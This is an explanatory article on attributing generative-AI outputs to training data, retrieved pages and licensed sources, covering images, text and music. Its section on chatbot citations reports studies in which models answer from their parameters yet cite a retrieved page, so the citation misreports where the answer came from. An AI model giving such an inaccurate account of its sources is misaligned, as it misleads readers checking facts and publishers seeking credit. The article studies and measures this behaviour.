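Suppose a training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of a red lighthouse, and all the other lighthouses in the data are white. A model draws this lighthouse red if it was trained on at least three of the ten photographs, and white otherwise.

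| Photographs removed | Photographs left | Colour in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Red |
| Any one | 9 | Red |
| Any seven | 3 | Red |
| Any eight | 2 | White |
| All ten | 0 | White |

A leave-one-out test gives each of the ten photographs an influence of zero, so their scores add up to zero, even though together they are the only reason the lighthouse is red. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of interaction as one reason why a group's influence isn't the sum of its images' individual scores.

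Removing one artist's work at a time reveals a group of images' influence only if the whole group belongs to one artist. If a single photographer took all ten pictures, removing that photographer's work turns the lighthouse white. If ten photographers took one each, removing any one of them changes nothing. It would be correct to tell each photographer "The output would have been the same without you", but wrong to tell the ten as a group that their work had no effect.

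Dai and Gifford base their definition on counterfactual causation and cite a 1973 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. That approach has a well-known difficulty with cases that have more causes than necessary. If two people throw stones at a window at the same moment and either stone would have broken it, the window would have broken without the first stone and also without the second, but few people would conclude that the stones played no part. Another option is to share the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the photographs in every possible order and each time credits the one that changes the result. This gives each photograph a tenth of the credit. That tenth is a share of a joint effect, and it doesn't mean that removing one photograph would change a tenth of the picture.

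Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy explains their results. They conjecture that the features a model learns are spread over many training images, so the model can learn them from the others when one is missing. If so, removing duplicates from a training set should make outputs easier to attribute, but they haven't tested this.

One of their checks removed groups of images, but it didn't test redundant groups because the images were grouped at random. They divided the digits into 96 random units and removed one unit at a time, to rule out the possibility that the radius shrinks only because one image is a smaller fraction of a larger set. The radius still fell as the sets grew. If someone divided the lighthouse data into 96 random batches, the ten photographs would almost certainly end up in several batches, and removing one batch would usually leave at least three of them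 behind. Similarly, in the 2024 unlearning study, removing 4,000 well-chosen photographs had a large effect, while removing 4,000 random ones had little.

The two lines of research therefore agree more than they seem to. An output can depend heavily on a few hundred images without depending noticeably on any one of them. Dai and Gifford say their findings do not rule out attribution to groups, and in 2024 they listed as a limitation the lack of tests that remove several sources together.

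Testing groups is difficult because there are so many of them. The 162,770 images in the largest training set form more than 13 billion pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous, so researchers have to decide in advance which groups to test. Murata and colleagues use object categories and artistic styles. They start from the full model, make it unlearn one group at a time, and measure how much worse each resulting model accounts for a given output. On a standard set of small images, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. It also identified the most influential group more reliably than CLIP similarity did, although CLIP was sometimes competitive at ranking the top few. Even from a reliable result, a user would learn that Impressionist paintings influenced a picture, but not which painter to credit or pay.

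### From the ensembles to commercial generators

Dai and Gifford could switch off parts of their models because they had designed them that way. Nobody can do this with Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, because every training image adjusted the same parameters. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls the method "absolute", in contrast to earlier approximations. That is fair for the ensembles, but applying the result to a commercial generator means assuming that the generator behaves like them. The comparison with 1,282 retrained models supports this assumption for small pictures of digits.

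Commercial generators also train on far more data, about a billion images for some models, compared with 162,770 for the largest ensemble. Dai and Gifford's experiments cover a 600-fold range of sizes, and reaching a billion means extending the trend by another factor of 6,000. In their 2024 paper, they extrapolated to 100 million images and predicted changes too small for people to notice. The effect plausibly shrinks as the collection grows, since a larger collection usually contains more images that can stand in for each other. Its exact size is much less certain, particularly when measured by what a picture shows rather than by its pixels.

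A trend in averages also leaves room for exceptions. Dai and Gifford note that even models trained on a billion images occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, and they accept that such an output can be attributable. Their own test could miss the connection in some of these cases. Georgiev and colleagues mention that the developers of DALL-E 2 greatly reduced memorisation by removing duplicates, which suggests that models tend to memorise images that appear many times in their training data. If a model copies a photograph that appears fifty times, deleting one of the fifty files will probably change nothing, so the radius would be tiny even though the output is a copy.

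This matters because the researchers suggest that a company could keep generating pictures until one has a sufficiently small radius, and so guarantee that the picture is unattributable. In the lighthouse example, the red picture would pass a test of single photographs at the first attempt. The company could truthfully say that no single training image was necessary for the picture, but it would be overstating what the test shows if it said that the picture did not depend on existing photographs at all.

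All of these experiments used diffusion models. Dai and Gifford think the same decline is likely in other kinds of model, because they believe redundancy is a property of the data. MIT's announcement calls it an open question whether the decline occurs in large language models.

### Headlines that said tracing was impossible

Stable Attribution claimed to find the sources of a picture without evidence that it could. Some coverage of Dai and Gifford's paper made the opposite mistake and reported that the sources can never be found. The paper's title says that outputs are "often" unattributable. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) left that word out of its headline, though the article says "most". According to the headline of Europa Press' *Un hallazgo del MIT revela que ninguna obra o autor influye* (2026), no work or author by itself influences the image an AI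 generates.

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* went further. Its headline said that, according to a new study, such proof is "impossible". The article added that removing an artist's work from the training data would not change an output, even one that looks exactly like that work. This contradicts the paper's caveat about near-identical copies, where an artist would have the best chance of showing a connection. MIT News repeated the word "impossible" when it listed the article among its press coverage.

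Dai and Gifford used strong language before the reporters did. In their discussion section, they write that attribution is "practically impossible" on contemporary diffusion models. They define attribution there as finding one unit of training data that can be held responsible, and they exclude groups from the claim. A reader who sees the phrase without the definition will take it to cover every kind of tracing. MIT's announcement is careful in places, but it also contains the line "The connection itself has disappeared," referring to the link between outputs and training data. In the lighthouse example, the output is still connected to the training data through ten photographs instead of one.

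Some reports illustrated the finding with famous artists. Semafor wrote that a model might still produce something resembling a Picasso after all of Picasso's work was removed. Kaptur pointed out that a similar example in the coverage, about the *Mona Lisa*, isn't in the paper. A model can't draw a particular painting without information about it, so the information behind a recognisable version must have come from reproductions, parodies or descriptions elsewhere in the data. Removing one file, or even everything filed under the artist's name, would leave those in place.

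In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column in The Art Newspaper, Yavuz (2026) put this question to Dai using David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* as an example. Dai called the scenario speculative but said a model could still generate something resembling the painting if the training data contained traces of it. He added that if every artist withdrew at once and all the artwork were gone, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

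## Matching passages and citations in generated text

Generated pictures rarely contain exact copies of training pictures, so tools like Stable Attribution have to search for resemblance. Text is easier to search because a generated paragraph usually contains phrases that somebody wrote before, and a computer can look them up word for word. An exact match is good evidence that a phrase was in the training data, and a session log is good evidence that a chatbot's model received a certain web page as input. Product descriptions often go further and present the matching document or the cited page as the reason for the answer.

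### How OLMoTrace works

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, launched OLMoTrace in April 2025. The tool works on OLMo, a family of language models whose training data Ai2 publishes in full. After getting an answer from OLMo, a user can click a button to highlight phrases in it and see training documents that contain them. For the largest model the tool covered at launch, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

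1. Find matching phrases. The software looks for every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the software drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the unusual ones. For each phrase, the software multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Long phrases and rare words give small products. The software keeps the phrases with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
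3. Fetch documents. The software retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge. Overlapping phrases become one highlight, and extracts from the same document become one entry.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the word-matching formula that Chang and colleagues compared with their own method.

The first step is fast because Ai2 sorted the training data in advance. Every position in the data has an entry in a list, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the text from that word onward would go in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest run of text with it. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

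BM25 gives each document a score by adding up a term for every word *q* in the query, which here is the user's question together with the model's answer:

score = Σ *w*(*q*) × *f*(*q*) (*k* + 1) / (*f*(*q*) + *k* (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

Here *f*(*q*) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *w*(*q*) is a weight that is larger for words that few documents contain. The constants *k* and *b* are often set to 1.5 and 0.75. In a document of average length, a word contributes its weight if it occurs once, 1.43 times its weight if it occurs twice, and only 2.17 times its weight if it occurs ten times. Each repetition therefore adds less than the one before, and a long document doesn't score higher just because it is long.

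Liu and colleagues checked the ranking by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a document about heart attack symptoms gets 0 and one about a specific symptom of breast cancer gets 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. A human expert who had graded an earlier version gave averages of 1.90 and 1.43. These are decent scores for a search engine, but they only measure whether a document is on the right topic.

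As with Stable Attribution, the search doesn't involve the model, so OLMoTrace would return the same documents if a person had written the answer.

### What a matching passage shows

Liu and colleagues write in their limitations section that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as citations or supporting evidence for it. They chose word matching because influence functions would take too much computation on trillions of tokens. They say the method relies on the heuristic that documents sharing the output's wording are likely to have influenced it.

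Ai2's publicity for OLMoTrace was less careful. Its press release was titled "First-Ever Look Inside an LLM" and told users that they could now "verify the sources behind key model outputs". According to GeekWire, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told reporters at a briefing that the tool turned "a black box to a glass box". But OLMoTrace searches the training data and does not examine the model itself. The same article quotes Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, whose description was much closer to the paper's: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

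Some reporters dropped the caveat. VentureBeat wrote that users could see "exactly where and how the model learned the information". According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, users can determine whether a response comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or "pure hallucination".

Matching can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found that phrase in the training data. If OLMo had given the wrong year, most of the sentence could still have matched, and the wrong year could have matched too if a web page in the training data contained the same mistake. A correct answer may also have no match because the model learned the fact from pages that worded it differently. *Influential Training Data Retrieval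 for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own retrieval method, BM25, can likewise miss relevant training examples that use other words.

Anthropic studied how its Claude model adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to complex internal processes. GeekWire reported that Ai2 researchers then found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in Ai2's own training data. GeekWire concluded that a model had possibly, "or maybe even probably", just repeated an answer from training. The match makes copying possible, but a model that can add would also answer 95, and the data was used to train OLMo, not Claude. A better test would give the model similar sums that aren't in its training data. If it does just as well on those, copying is a poor explanation.

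Still, OLMoTrace offers much better evidence than Stable Attribution did. A long, unusual phrase rarely appears twice by coincidence, and the user can read the document that contains it. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits, which shows that the phrase wasn't new. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) suggests that string matching may work for attributing some facts but not for style.

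The tool also helps find faults. Liu told VentureBeat that it had helped Ai2 discover bad data in the later stages of OLMo 2's training. In an example reported by The Decoder, OLMo misstated how recent its knowledge was, and the tool found the same error in examples used for fine-tuning, a short round of training after the main one. In such a case, developers could test whether the examples caused the error by removing them, repeating the fine-tuning and asking the model again.

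An accurate label for this kind of search can be short. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its search for similar training passages as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

### How a chatbot comes to cite a page

AI search products such as Perplexity retrieve pages before the model answers. The software splits the pages into passages and gives the most promising ones to the model, which writes an answer with markers that point to them. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026), Anthropic's Claude gives each passage an ID, cites the IDs of passages that support its claims, and displays them as links. Other systems write the answer first and then look for a supporting page, which may well confirm the answer but can't have contributed to it.

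A citation can identify a source that supports a statement or one that caused the model to write it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first corroborative and the second contributive. Readers who want to check a fact need corroborative citations, while publishers who want payment for their contribution need contributive ones.

A model may produce an answer, such as the Eiffel Tower's height, from its parameters even when a page in its input contains that answer. It may then cite a page because the page agrees with the answer, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls post-rationalisation. Readers can't tell from the citation alone whether the model used the page to produce the answer.

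### Whether the model used the page it cited

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, which Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, appended them to other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited.

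The paper's abstract states that answers often lack faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". But the 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. They did not count how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead, although the article was still in its input. This happened for about 14% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based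 on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a comparison without the added words. In one test, they picked only documents that the model was already citing for another sentence. After they added the words, the model cited 79–90% of these documents. That rate would look terrible without the comparison, but it is lower than the original 100%.

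Both experiments show that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not where the answer came from, since the model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly by changing the facts, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the new value, it had followed the passages, and if it repeated the old one, it had answered from its parameters.

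Across six models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the model's parameters. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those answers still carried a citation. The share of answers that came from the parameters depends on how implausible the new value is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave the altered value along with the original one and a note that the source seemed wrong.

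These models followed the passages most of the time, which is good news for citations, but that doesn't show they needed the original pages to answer. Abbas and colleagues also asked one model the questions without any passages, and it could produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims. When the passages contained a different value, the model followed them in 191 of those 220 cases. For those 191 claims, removing the page may well leave the original answer unchanged, even though altering the page changes it.

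Companies often check citations with a program that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. In this experiment, such programs did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from the model's parameters. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that matches its answer. This doesn't quite fit their test, because they had removed the original value from every passage, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The explanation fits ordinary use better, because when the page and the parameters contain the same answer, even a perfect check of support can't show which one the answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that finding out requires looking inside the model, and traces citing to particular internal components.

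### Pages that the model read but did not credit

An answer can also fail to cite pages that the system read. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 search models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of web pages cited from the number in the search log, and they call the difference the attribution gap.

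| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 1,242 | 817 | 120 |
| Answers with no citations | 1,309 | 2,198 | 663 |

The gap between logged and cited pages is clearest for Gemini, which gave no citations in 92% of its answers. For at least 1,381 of those answers, the log listed pages that it could have cited. GPT-4o appears to have almost no gap, but a company can eliminate the gap by logging fewer pages, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs listed little besides the pages that GPT-4o went on to cite. They point out that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in the log at all.

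The paper calls the gap "ecosystem exploitation" and treats every page in a log as relevant content that the model "consumed". The researchers assumed that the companies had already filtered out irrelevant pages, but didn't test whether any page affected an answer. The gap therefore measures how many pages went uncredited, not how many contributed. Any page, cited or not, may have made no difference to the answer. These models are now old, and the products may behave differently today.

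Adding more links would close the gap, but it wouldn't show readers which pages mattered. It might also please users, since *Search Arena* (2025) found that people tend to prefer answers with more citations. According to Creative Commons, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required Google in June 2026 to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately and to publish an explanation of its methods. For the explanation to be useful, Google would have to state whether a link means that the model read the page, that the page supports the answer, or that the answer depended on the page.

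### Removing a page and running the model again

To find out whether an answer depended on a page, engineers can remove the page from the model's input and run the model again. This is a leave-one-out test, but a far cheaper one than for training data because nobody has to train a new model. For an answer *R* to a question *Q* with a set of retrieved pages *C*, the score of page *i* is

log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *i*)

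where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If removing a page lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the page scores 1.39. If the probability only falls to 0.79, it scores 0.01.

The cost rises quickly if the aim is to score sentences rather than pages. A hundred sentences need 101 runs: one with everything in place and one without each sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

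- The software stores intermediate results for the text before the removed sentence and reuses them, which saves about half the work.
- It removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With ten paragraphs, it might keep two.
- A smaller model from the same family estimates the scores for the large one.

Together, these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster but somewhat less accurate. The scores still describe how the model depends on its input, and they can't identify anything in the training data.

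ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, repeatedly removes about half the sentences at random and records how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a simple formula that gives each sentence a weight and predicts the result by adding the weights of the sentences present. Most weights end up at zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to find the two most important sentences out of 98. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the answer more than removing those with the most similar embeddings.

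Random removal also handles redundant pages better than a leave-one-out test does. Suppose pages A and B both contain the answer, and the model needs only one of them to get it right. A leave-one-out test gives both pages zero, as with the ten photographs of the red lighthouse. Random removal will sometimes take out both. The model is always right when A is present, but only half the time when A is absent, because it then needs B. A therefore gets a positive weight, and so does B.

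If the model can also produce the answer from its parameters, it will still give that answer without A and B, so both pages get a weight near zero. This correctly shows that the answer didn't need the pages, but as the altered dates make clear, it doesn't show that the model ignored them. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate answers that followed the passages from answers that came from the parameters, it scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. ContextCite wasn't designed for that task, but a company that presented its scores as showing where an answer came from would be misusing them in the same way.

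### Why a guarantee of credit is hard

A stronger promise would be that a system always credits the documents that matter. Cohen and Zhang (2026) study a precise version of this promise in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*. Autoregressive models write one token at a time, as chatbots generally do. The system returns an answer and a list of credited documents, and any document left off the list must have made hardly any difference to the answer. More precisely, if the system sometimes leaves a document off the list, the answers it gives in those cases must be about as likely as they would be if it had never had the document.

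Cohen and Zhang prove that applying the rule to each token and crediting every document that any token needed can fail, even if every step follows the rule perfectly. Their counterexample has one document and two-letter answers. The first letter is *a* with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise *b*, whether or not the system has the document. After *a*, the document gives the system an even chance of writing another *a*, with credit, instead of *b*. After *b*, the system always writes *a* and credits the document, even though it would have written *a* anyway.

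| Answer | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 5%, credited | 0% |
| *ab* | 5%, not credited | 10% |
| *ba* | 90%, credited | 90% |

Whenever the system gives no credit, its answer is *ab*. Without the document, it would give that answer only 10% of the time, so the guarantee fails for the answer as a whole. It fails because the system gives unnecessary credit for *ba*, which removes the most common answer from the uncredited ones.

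Another approach is to add credits to a finished model's answers without changing them. Cohen and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, the number of model queries this requires roughly doubles with each extra token in the answer. A 300-token answer would need about 2³⁰⁰ queries, a number with 91 digits. A program can avoid this by crediting far more documents than necessary. At the extreme, crediting every document for every answer trivially satisfies the rule.

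The result is about guarantees that hold for every possible model, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for particular answers. It also assumes the program can only query the model from outside and must preserve its outputs exactly. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether small changes to the outputs would make the task easier. Their proofs cover only documents the system has available while it answers, and they expect guarantees about training data to be even harder.

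## Percentages of credit in AI answers and music

A citation links an answer to a source but doesn't show how much the source contributed. Some companies express that contribution as a percentage, often because they want to pay the people who made the sources. A percentage is a stronger claim than a link because it implies that someone has measured every contribution on the same scale and that the contributions add up to the whole.

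### How ProRata divides an answer

ProRata runs Gist, a search chatbot that answers questions using articles from participating publishers. An "attribution bar" shows each publisher's share of the answer. In *Where to next*, a post on the company's website, ProRata's chief business officer, Jansen, compares the bar to the nutrition label on packaged food and writes that the technology makes it clear "which sources shaped the response and to what degree". ProRata keeps half of the advertising revenue and divides the other half among the publishers according to their shares.

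Josh Freeman, a vice-president at ProRata, described the method to Ellis (2025), in *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution*:

1. The software selects licensed articles that are relevant to the question.
2. It turns them into a coherent answer.
3. It takes each claim in the answer and compares it with the articles in ProRata's databases.
4. It works out what percentage of the claims come from each publication, and adds links.

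Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Five match articles from publisher A, three match articles from B and two match articles from C. The bar shows 50%, 30% and 20%. If the advertisements next to the answer earn a dollar, A gets 25 cents, B gets 15 and C gets 10.

ProRata can know from the first step which articles the model processed, whereas Stable Attribution had no comparable information about any picture. But the percentages come from the last two steps, which begin after the answer is finished. In CJR's *A Cash Infusion from Chatbots?* (2025), ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, describes the matching similarly, and the magazine compares it to the anti-plagiarism software that professors use. Such software finds matching text, but the professor still has to work out how the match came about.

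A matching article may not be one that the model was given. Freeman says the software compares claims with the databases, which hold far more than the few articles it selected for the question. According to CJR, the calculation also depends on which source reported the information first. Suppose *The Atlantic* reports a resignation on Monday, the *Financial Times* reports it on Tuesday, and the model is given only the second article. A rule that favours the first report would credit *The Atlantic* for a claim that came from the *Financial Times* article. The resulting percentage doesn't show what shaped the answer, although there are good reasons to reward whoever broke the story.

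The model may also have learned the fact in training. Freeman says that ProRata always knows the source of the content in its answers because it retrieves licensed articles and doesn't train a language model on them. But CJR reports that publishers let ProRata train its model on their archives, so either one account is wrong or they refer to different models. Regardless, a language model must be trained on a great deal of text before it can write an answer. The experiments with altered dates showed that it can then state a fact from its parameters while citing a page.

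Counting claims also treats them all as equally important. If a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the answer adds the opening hours and the ticket price from another publisher, the publisher that supplied the height gets only a third of the credit. An article that gave the answer its structure but none of its claims gets no credit.

ProRata could test how much an article shaped an answer by removing the article from the model's input and generating the answer again. That would take longer than the hundred milliseconds Gross quotes for the current calculation. Without such a test, the company could still truthfully write "Half of the claims in this answer match articles from publisher A", which is close to Freeman's description. The comparison with a nutrition label suggests more than a match, because a food manufacturer knows what went into the product.

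### How "30% Beatles, 10% Queen" spread

In December 2025, Sony's AI research division publicised a method for tracing the training tracks behind AI-generated music. According to Sony AI's *Protecting Creator’s Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), the method could help platforms trace the "creative DNA" of generated songs, "revealing which human works shaped a machine’s composition".

The technology drew wide attention on 16 February 2026, when the Japanese financial newspaper Nikkei reported on it. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) reports Nikkei's claim that the technology could measure how much each song had contributed, and quotes the newspaper's example of "30% of the music used by The Beatles and 10% by Queen". The figures were an illustration, and it isn't clear whether Sony or Nikkei came up with them.

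Other outlets repeated the example with slight changes. On the same day, ARY News' *Sony develops technology to track copyrighted music in AI songs* (2026) described a song as "30% derived from The Beatles and 10% from Queen". heise online's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music* said that the software "can determine the percentage shares of copyrighted works". A week later, SoundGuys (2026) wrote that the software quantifies contributions "by percentile", which would be a ranking rather than a share.

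Sony also encouraged high expectations. *Sony develops technology to trace origin of AI-made music* (2026), a Kyodo news agency report in Japan Today, cites Sony Group as saying that composers, songwriters and publishers will be able to use the technology to demand compensation from AI developers.

Some reporting was more careful. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)* called the work exploratory research and noted that Sony had announced no commercial rollout. But the outlet's follow-up, *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*, concluded that the method "can pinpoint which training songs influenced an AI’s output". On 17 February, Complete Music Update complained that publications had largely repeated Nikkei's claims at face value. It pointed out that the method produces a score for each track,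 and that turning those scores into percentages for each artist would take a lot more work.

### What Sony's researchers measured

Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, trained a diffusion model on 115,000 music tracks (about 4,356 hours). They then adapted a method developed for images. The model unlearns a piece it generated, and each training track's score is how much the model's error on that track rises as a result. If the error rises from 0.200 to 0.204, the track scores 0.004. A high score suggests that the model uses the same parameters for that track and the generated piece.

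Unlearning one piece took about 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end Nvidia AI chip, and scoring all the training tracks took about five hours on eight H100s. Complete Music Update estimated the cost at about $250 per generated piece. If the cost grew in proportion to the size of the training set, it would be about $22,000 per piece for a model trained on ten million tracks.

To check the method, Choi and colleagues chose 40 training tracks and had the model unlearn each in turn. The track it had just unlearned should then get the highest score. With one version of the method, that track's average rank was 6,616th. The software had padded short tracks with silence to two minutes, and the model was unlearning the silence along with the music. Once the researchers excluded the silence, the unlearned track always ranked first.

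This result, which Music Business Worldwide called "perfect identification", covers only the easiest case. Choi and colleagues point out that unlearning a training track is like tracing an output that exactly duplicates a training track. For new music, where nobody knew the right answer, the team generated 16 two-minute pieces and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods, but did not retrain the model to see which scores were right.

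| Method | What it compares | Uses the music model? | Correlation with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | The model's internal activity for two tracks | Yes | 0.56 |
| CLAP | General audio embeddings | No | 0.46 |
| CLEWS | Embeddings for recognising versions of a song | No | 0.32 |
| RPS | Features and errors in the model's last layer | Yes | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. These figures matter because, according to Nikkei, Sony's technology connects to the music model if the developer cooperates and otherwise compares the generated music with existing music. The same song could therefore get different percentages depending on whether the developer cooperated.

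Complete Music Update took the results to mean that methods with and without access to the model give very different answers. The answers do differ a good deal, but access isn't the whole explanation, since the method that agreed least with unlearning also uses the model. The methods could also agree on the few most influential tracks despite a low correlation across all 115,000. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier music study in which similarity and estimated influence matched poorly on average but agreed on the most influential items.

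### Turning scores into percentages

Suppose the scores are correct. Three training tracks score 4, 2 and 2, in thousandths, and each of the other 114,997 tracks scores 0.001. Dividing a track's score by the total gives a percentage that depends on how many tracks the total includes.

| Tracks included | Total score | Share of the top track |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 8.997 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 17.997 | 22% |
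| 115,000 | 122.997 | 3% |

Every row uses the same model, song and scores. The tiny scores might be real contributions or just noise, and nothing in the list shows where to set the cut-off, so somebody has to choose. In this example, that choice can change the top track's payment by a factor of fifteen.

There is also more than one way to put the scores on a common scale. Choi and colleagues used two in their graphs, to compare the methods rather than to divide money. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Softmax replaces each score *s* with *eˢ* and divides by the sum, so the results add up to 1. Across all 115,000 tracks, simple division gives the top track 3%. Min-max scaling followed by division gives it 50%, because the small scores all become zero. Softmax gives it 0.05%, and that figure would change if the researchers measured the error in different units.

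Negative scores cause another difficulty. Han and colleagues report that some training items that sound like an output make the model less likely to produce it. If a fourth track with a score of −3 joins the top three, the total falls from 8 to 5 and the top track's share rises from 50% to 80%. Counting negative scores as zero is another choice that the designers of a royalty system could make.

A figure like "30% Beatles" also requires adding up the scores of each artist's tracks. Suppose the top track is a singer's only recording, and a composer made 5,000 of the tracks that score 0.001. If every track is included, the composer gets 4.1% of the credit and the singer gets 3.3%. If only the top three are included, the singer gets 50% and the composer gets nothing. Adding up the scores also assumes that the tracks' effects add up, which is wrong if the tracks can substitute for one another,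 as the ten lighthouse photographs could.

### How well the scores predict retraining

The example assumed that the scores were accurate. The best way to check real scores is to compare them with what happens when the model is retrained on less data. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) does this for a model that composes piano music, which researchers had retrained on many random parts of its training data. The correlation between the scores and the retraining results was 0.32 for the best of four methods and 0.09 for the worst. On a larger model that generates audio, which was too expensive to retrain, some methods returned nearly the same tracks whatever the output was.

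In the other 2026 paper, Han, Liu and their co-authors looked at the same problem in four versions of two music generators. They fine-tuned each on 30,000 ten-second clips, generated 480 pieces and split every score into three parts:

score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part of a clip's score is its average across all the generated pieces. The group part is what the clip adds, on average, for a group of pieces with similar scores, and the specific part is what remains for a single piece. Ignoring groups, suppose clip A scores 5, 6 and 7 for three pieces and clip B scores 0, 0 and 6. A has the higher score for the third piece, but A's average is 6 and B's is 2, so the specific part is only 1 for A and 4 for B. If royalties were based on the full scores, A would earn more than B from every piece. That might be fair payment for helping to build the model, but telling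 a listener that A mattered most to the third piece in particular would be misleading.

The global part accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and method, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. Two companies using the same model but different methods could therefore pay quite different people.

The scores do contain information about influence. Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest specific scores for a prompt and fine-tuned the model again. On average, this reduced the probability of the pieces made from that prompt more than that of other pieces in the same group. This held for all four models and both methods they tested this way. But each test removed a tenth of the training clips, so it can't show that one clip deserves 2% and another 1%.

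Some newer methods predict the results of retraining much better, at least for images. Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI took 20 generated pictures at a time and had each method pick the most influential 2% of the training images for each picture. They removed all the picked images, retrained the model and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. Removing the images picked by a good method should change the pictures more than removing random images does. In the table, 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means its pictures were always less like the originals than those made after random removal.

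| Method | Small photographs | Artworks | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unlearning method | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAS, based on influence functions | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| New unlearning method | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

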